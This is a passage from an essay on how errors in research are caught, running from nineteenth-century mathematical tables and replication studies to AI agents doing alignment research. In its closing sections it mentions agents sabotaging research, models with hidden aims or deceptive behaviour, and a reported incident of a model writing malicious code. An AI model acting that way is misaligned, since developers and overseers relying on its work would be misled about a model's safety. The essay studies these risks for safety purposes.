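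Holding a person responsible for a system's work can also do harm. Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, this one protects the system and the company behind it. A junior researcher who signs hundreds of pages of an agent's work would be in that position, and readers might assume someone had checked it.

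The case for signatures is that people who expect to be blamed can take precautions without understanding every step. They can hire an outside reviewer, keep the logs, plant errors to see whether the agents find them, or use a model with a better record. These lower $e$ before anyone signs. Large scientific teams already depend on this. The particle physics paper that Hardwig discusses had 99 authors, none of whom could have checked all of it. A named person, unlike a model, can also be made to correct the paper.

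This seems right for most research, if the signer has the time and authority to take such precautions and can refuse to sign. But Hardwig's physicists had a colleague for each part of the work who understood it and would answer for it. With AI agents, there may be parts that nobody understands. A contribution statement should then identify which model did each part, who checked it and how, and any part that nobody checked.

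Signatures offer people less protection in alignment research, because an executive who wrongly signs off on a powerful model may face no consequences until the model has caused serious damage. A refusal to sign would be more effective if the signer could take it to a regulator, as DeNino took his evidence outside the laboratory.

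## Correction after publication by users and replicators

When the technician, the principal and the reviewers all miss an error, the people who use the work may still find it. Publishers of mathematical tables depended on this, and printed errata, or lists of known mistakes with their corrections. Lardner was surprised by how many mistakes people had found just by using the tables. He took forty volumes at random and counted more than 3,700 errors listed in their errata. One set of tables for correcting the moon's position had seven large pages of errata listing more than 1,100 mistakes, and readers then found mistakes in that list.

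### Corrections that needed correcting

The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 printed corrections for the nineteen errors in Taylor's logarithms, which had been on sale for forty years. One error was in the cosine of 14° 18′ 3″, where the last four digits should have been 3298 instead of 3398, but the list gave the angle as 4° 18′ 3″. The almanac for 1833 changed the angle to 14° 18′ 2″, which was also wrong. When Lardner wrote about this in July 1834, the almanac for 1835 was already out, so the next chance to correct it there was the almanac for 1836.

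Lardner called the second mistake much greater than the first, but it probably caused a careful reader less trouble. Someone misled by the first would have turned to 4° 18′ 3″, found a completely different number, and had no idea where to look next. Someone misled by the second would have turned to 14° 18′ 2″, where the digits should be about 3303, and the faulty 3398 was in the next entry. A careless reader could have done more damage there by changing 3303 to 3298, which would have left two wrong entries instead of one.

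A good correction may also fail to reach the people who need it. The *Opus Palatinum*, a large collection of trigonometrical tables, came out in 1596 with an error that ran through 86 pages. The mathematician Pitiscus recalculated all of them and published the new pages in 1607, but they replaced the old ones in only a few copies. In 1778 the Berlin author Schulze reprinted the whole error because he worked from an uncorrected copy in the Berlin Academy's library. The new pages also contained a fresh mistake, two swapped column labels, which is one way to recognise a corrected copy.

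Lardner used such stories to argue that only a machine could produce reliable tables. *Automatic Computation* objects that he ignored how much decades of use had "purified" older tables. The criticism is fair, since somebody had already found the 3,700 errors he counted.

However, users are more likely to catch errors in the entries of a table that they look up often. Suppose each person who looks up a wrong entry has a 1% chance of noticing the error. If 500 people look it up, at least one will almost certainly notice. If only ten do, there is a 90% chance that none will. Even for a popular entry, an average of 99 people will rely on the wrong number before somebody notices. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the number is used for.

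### The wrong leap year

Sailors relied on the numbers in John Hamilton Moore's *The Practical Navigator* to find their latitude. At noon a navigator measured the sun's height and combined it with the sun's declination, its angle north or south of the equator, which he looked up by date. An error of one minute of arc in the declination shifted his calculated position by one nautical mile.

Most later editions of Moore's book treated 1800 as a leap year. The calendar omits the leap day in most years that end a century, including 1800, so the book's table of the sun's declination was a day out. The declination changes by almost 24 minutes of arc a day around the equinoxes and hardly at all around the solstices. A navigator who tested the table in June would have found it accurate, but one who relied on it in March or September could be more than 20 miles off.

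The American navigator Nathaniel Bowditch found the mistake when he compared the table with the *Nautical Almanac*. In a preface reprinted by the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator, he wrote that the error was 23 miles in places, called it "a very criminal inattention", and blamed it for the loss of two ships north of Turk's Island in the Caribbean.

Bowditch had an interest in criticizing Moore's book, since his preface advertised a rival to it. He had corrected thousands of errors for the American editions of Moore's book before publishing his own in 1802, according to Linda Hall Library's *Nathaniel Bowditch*. His figure of 23 miles matches the error a one-day slip would cause. His claim about the two ships is harder to check, since a ship can hit a reef for several reasons at once, but an error of that size could easily have caused a wreck.

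Ocean Navigator reports that Bowditch recalculated Moore's tables and found about 8,000 errors, many of which Moore had copied from earlier books. Most of the errors probably did little harm, but nobody could have told from the total which ones would sink a ship.

### What other laboratories did not hear about Vienna

Users can act on a correction only if somebody publishes it. After James Chadwick's blind test of the Vienna counters in December 1927, Stefan Meyer offered to publicly retract the institute's results at once. Chadwick declined, and they agreed to let the matter drop.

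This spared the Viennese some embarrassment and suited Cambridge too. Much of the evidence for Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom came from people counting flashes, so a public scandal about the method would also have cast doubt on his laboratory's results. Rutherford wrote to Hans Pettersson in the new year that they should settle their differences by private letter as far as possible, because arguments in journals only caused irritation.

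Physicists elsewhere still treated the dispute as open. In Berlin, Walther Bothe and his colleague Fränz kept investigating the disputed points, apparently unaware that Chadwick had been to Vienna.

Cambridge did publish useful research on how flash counting worked. Chadwick assigned it to two research students, Julius Chariton and Clement Lea, whose papers appeared in 1929. They found that three trained counters gave steadier results than twelve untrained people. But steady results were not enough, because the Viennese had also been consistent until Chadwick changed the order of the settings. The more important lesson, that experienced observers could fail a blind test, stayed private under the agreement. If Meyer had published his retraction, somebody might have tested Barnes at Columbia properly before Irving Langmuir did.

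### Replication

Replication is a more deliberate way to find errors after publication. Researchers test a published claim again with new evidence. Most readers will never do this themselves, so they rely on replicators, whose work, like a technician's, they cannot fully see.

In the best-known attempt to replicate many studies at once, a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration began repeating 100 studies from three leading journals in 2012. *Reproducibility* (2025) summarises the results, which came out in 2015. Only 36% of the replications produced a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and the effects were on average about half as large. The group blamed much of this on incentives, because scientists gain more from new findings than from checking old ones.

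*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026) reports a larger project, in which researchers tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other scientists reviewed each replication plan before the work began. The researchers found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples explain few of the failures. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

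The success rate falls from 55% to 49% if each paper counts once, however many of its claims the researchers tested. Which figure is better depends on whether the claims in a paper are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, counting five successes from one paper as more than one exaggerates the evidence.

The researchers also tried thirteen definitions of success, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. The definition that gave 75% pooled the original result with the new one, so the original result was counted as evidence for itself.

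A failed replication does not prove the original claim was false. The replicators may have made a mistake, or the circumstances may have changed. For example, someone repeating a 2009 American political study that used Barack Obama as an example has to choose between him and the current president. Some shrinkage was also likely because the project tested only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates.

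Replication is slow and covers few papers. Of 1,500 eligible papers, the researchers started work on 198 and finished 164, so almost nine in ten went unchecked. By the time the results appeared, readers had been relying on even the newest papers for more than seven years.

Repeating the calculations on the original data is cheaper than collecting new data. Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, found that such attempts succeeded more often for papers in journals that require authors to share their data. Repeating the calculations would catch a mistake in the analysis but not invented or badly measured data.

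### How errors in automated alignment research could go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues cite the 2015 psychology result to argue against relying on later correction in alignment research. They accept that science usually recovers from its mistakes, but think it recovers less well in fields where claims are hard to test.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that AI agents could do their best at alignment research and produce convincing work, yet lead developers to wrongly conclude that the next model is safe. They set aside two dangers that others have discussed at length. The agents might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, in which case the developers would at least know they had failed.

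Bowkis and colleagues focus on the "overall safety assessment", their term for an estimate of how likely it is that the next model has no hidden aims. Besides interpreting scores on proxies, somebody has to combine many uncertain results and choose which lines of research to pursue, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to judge these fuzzy tasks badly too. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the agents will learn people's mistakes along with their good judgement.

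This training also changes which errors remain. Suppose a batch of research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and human reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes most of the errors they catch, most of those that remain will be subtle.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
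| Errors that reviewers catch | 50 | 9 |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 41 |

In this example, the research has improved much less than it seems to have. Reviewers find 82% fewer errors, but the number they miss falls by only 18%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the training could also make the remaining errors harder to spot. The number missed could then rise even as reviewers find fewer and fewer.

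Agents may also make kinds of mistake that people seldom make, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose. Bowkis and colleagues count this as another reason to expect undetected errors, but such mistakes could be easier or harder to detect. A human reviewer is unlikely to share the mistake and will probably recognise it on seeing it. However, reviewers have learned where to look from the mistakes people make, and they may be hurrying through far more research than people could have produced.

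Errors matter more once agents begin to design the measures that other agents try to improve, because a flaw in a measure affects every study that uses it. The misprint in Vlacq's tables affected later tables in the same way. At present people usually design the measures, as they did with the "performance gap recovered" in Anthropic's April study.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even sound studies can add up to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory, the "persona selection model", which is real and was published in 2026.

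Suppose ten papers rely on the same theory, and each gives an honest estimate of a 10% chance that its conclusion is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten conclusions are wrong is one in ten billion. But if some of the doubt comes from the shared theory, that chance is at least as high as the chance that the theory is false, because a false theory would make all ten wrong.

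The table keeps each paper's total chance of being wrong at 10% and changes only how much of it comes from the theory.

| Chance that the theory is false | Chance that all ten papers are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 |

If there is even a 1% chance that the theory is wrong, then all ten papers are 100 million times more likely to be wrong together than someone who treated them as independent would think. The model might still have no hidden aims in that case, but the developer would have no good evidence of it.

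A developer who knows about the shared theory can allow for it. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about connections nobody has noticed, which can exist even when any two papers look unrelated. For example, suppose paper A is wrong if one coin lands heads, paper B is wrong if a second coin lands heads, and paper C is wrong if the two coins match. Knowing whether one paper is wrong doesn't help you predict whether either of the others is. But all three are wrong whenever both coins land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, twice as often as it would if the papers were independent. Someone who checked the papers only in pairs would miss this.

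The developer could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to work out, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Agents that share training data and methods may produce more closely connected research than people do. Measurements of shared errors between language models support this, although they come from questions with known answers, not research papers.

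### Why later correction may come too late

Bowditch could correct Moore's table after two wrecks because thousands of other ships were still afloat. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research lacks safe feedback of this kind, because developers might discover an error in a safety assessment only after releasing the model, and a sufficiently capable model might do irreversible harm. The agents would therefore have to get the difficult judgements right the first time.

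This argument is strong for models that greatly exceed human ability but weaker for current ones. After the AISI incident of July 2026, in which a maintainer refused a model's malicious code, the institute studied the failure and published an account of it within three months. The incident provided feedback from real misconduct, and the harm was tolerable. Bowkis and colleagues accept that developers can test their methods on current models, which often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways, but they doubt that the methods will keep working on models that do neither.

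They see two ways to train agents for work that people cannot judge reliably, and find problems with both. One is to train the agents on similar tasks that people can judge, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But somebody would have to judge those new tests to know whether it had. The other is to divide a hard judgement into easier parts. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue and a person decides a single point that settles the dispute. Some of the parts will still be difficult to judge, and existing methods cannot combine the answers well when their uncertainties are connected.

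### The case that people can judge most of this research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), he argues that developers should try extremely hard to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If people could align a system far beyond human ability by themselves, they could also align one of these less capable systems, so this approach would work whenever the purely human one would. It might also work when the human one would fail, because the AI systems could do research that people would be too slow or not clever enough to do.

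Carlsmith agrees that the plan depends on people being able to evaluate the research, either by examining the work itself or by examining how it came about. Readers of a physics textbook usually do some of both, since they can follow parts of the argument and also know that professors wrote it. Researchers often have good reason to think that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith admits that such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so people would have to examine its work more closely.

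The main argument is based on how people can check different kinds of research. On some tasks, the only aim is to raise a number. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, but experiments keep supplying new evidence, and Carlsmith thinks people have "a pretty good track record" of judging it. Much alignment research is of this kind. For example, if an agent claims that a training method makes models more honest, other researchers can try the method on other models.

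The hardest category is conceptual research, which Carlsmith defines as work that neither experiments nor formal proofs can do much to settle. Einstein's theory of relativity falls outside this definition, despite its new concepts, because physicists could test its predictions. An argument about how a system far more capable than any existing one would behave may well be an example. People mostly have to evaluate such an argument by thinking about it and seeing whether it convinces them, which Carlsmith regards as a weak check. Human experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

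Carlsmith's solution is to automate the empirical research first. Many automated researchers could then test ways of supervising AI systems, study how training carries over to new situations, and look for signs of hidden aims. The results would help people judge the conceptual work later.

Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies will put a lot of effort into the problem, because those that want AI systems to do biology or improve other AI systems need to evaluate that research too. But mistakes in those fields may matter less, and solutions from the rest of science may arrive after AI has begun to improve very quickly. Carlsmith concludes that "we have a real shot", and says that slowing the development of more capable systems remains extremely important.

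A reader of the essay objected that ordinary science needs conceptual work as well. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found figures of about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the two experiments would confirm both numbers. The reader suggested that one method measured something else, probably how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this, researchers can test it. The reader answered that people can check an explanation an AI system offers, but when the system reports that nothing is missing from a study, they have nothing to check. The reader's answer seems to be the better point, and the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues are often of this type.

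### What the disagreement depends on

Both sides agree that fuzzy judgements are dangerous and that experiments are useful, but they disagree about how much the experiments can reduce the need for those judgements.

The August study by Chen and colleagues supports Carlsmith's view on removing faults that are already well known. The agents' repairs held up in further tests, which people could check by ordinary means. But Desai and colleagues found weak agreement between safety benchmarks, so somebody still has to decide what a good score shows. Bowkis and colleagues are more convincing than Carlsmith about declaring a whole model safe.

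Carlsmith relies on people's record of judging ordinary science, but much of that record depends on corrections made years later. Reviewers at good journals accepted the papers in the 2026 replication project, including many claims that did not hold up, and a developer deciding on a release would be relying on judgements like theirs, made before any correction. Alignment researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can copy a model exactly and rerun an experiment on it the same day, so a replication need not take seven years. However, it would still repeat any mistake about what the experiment measures.

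There is less evidence on whether empirical research can make conceptual work easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues propose some experiments that would test this. Researchers could give an agent the notes from a project that people completed after the agent's training data ended, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could ask people to judge research in an unfamiliar field with an AI system's help, and compare their verdicts with those of experts. They could also have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with its own agents, tries to find them. If non-experts with AI help came close to the experts, and the second team found most of the hidden errors, Carlsmith's plan would look considerably safer.
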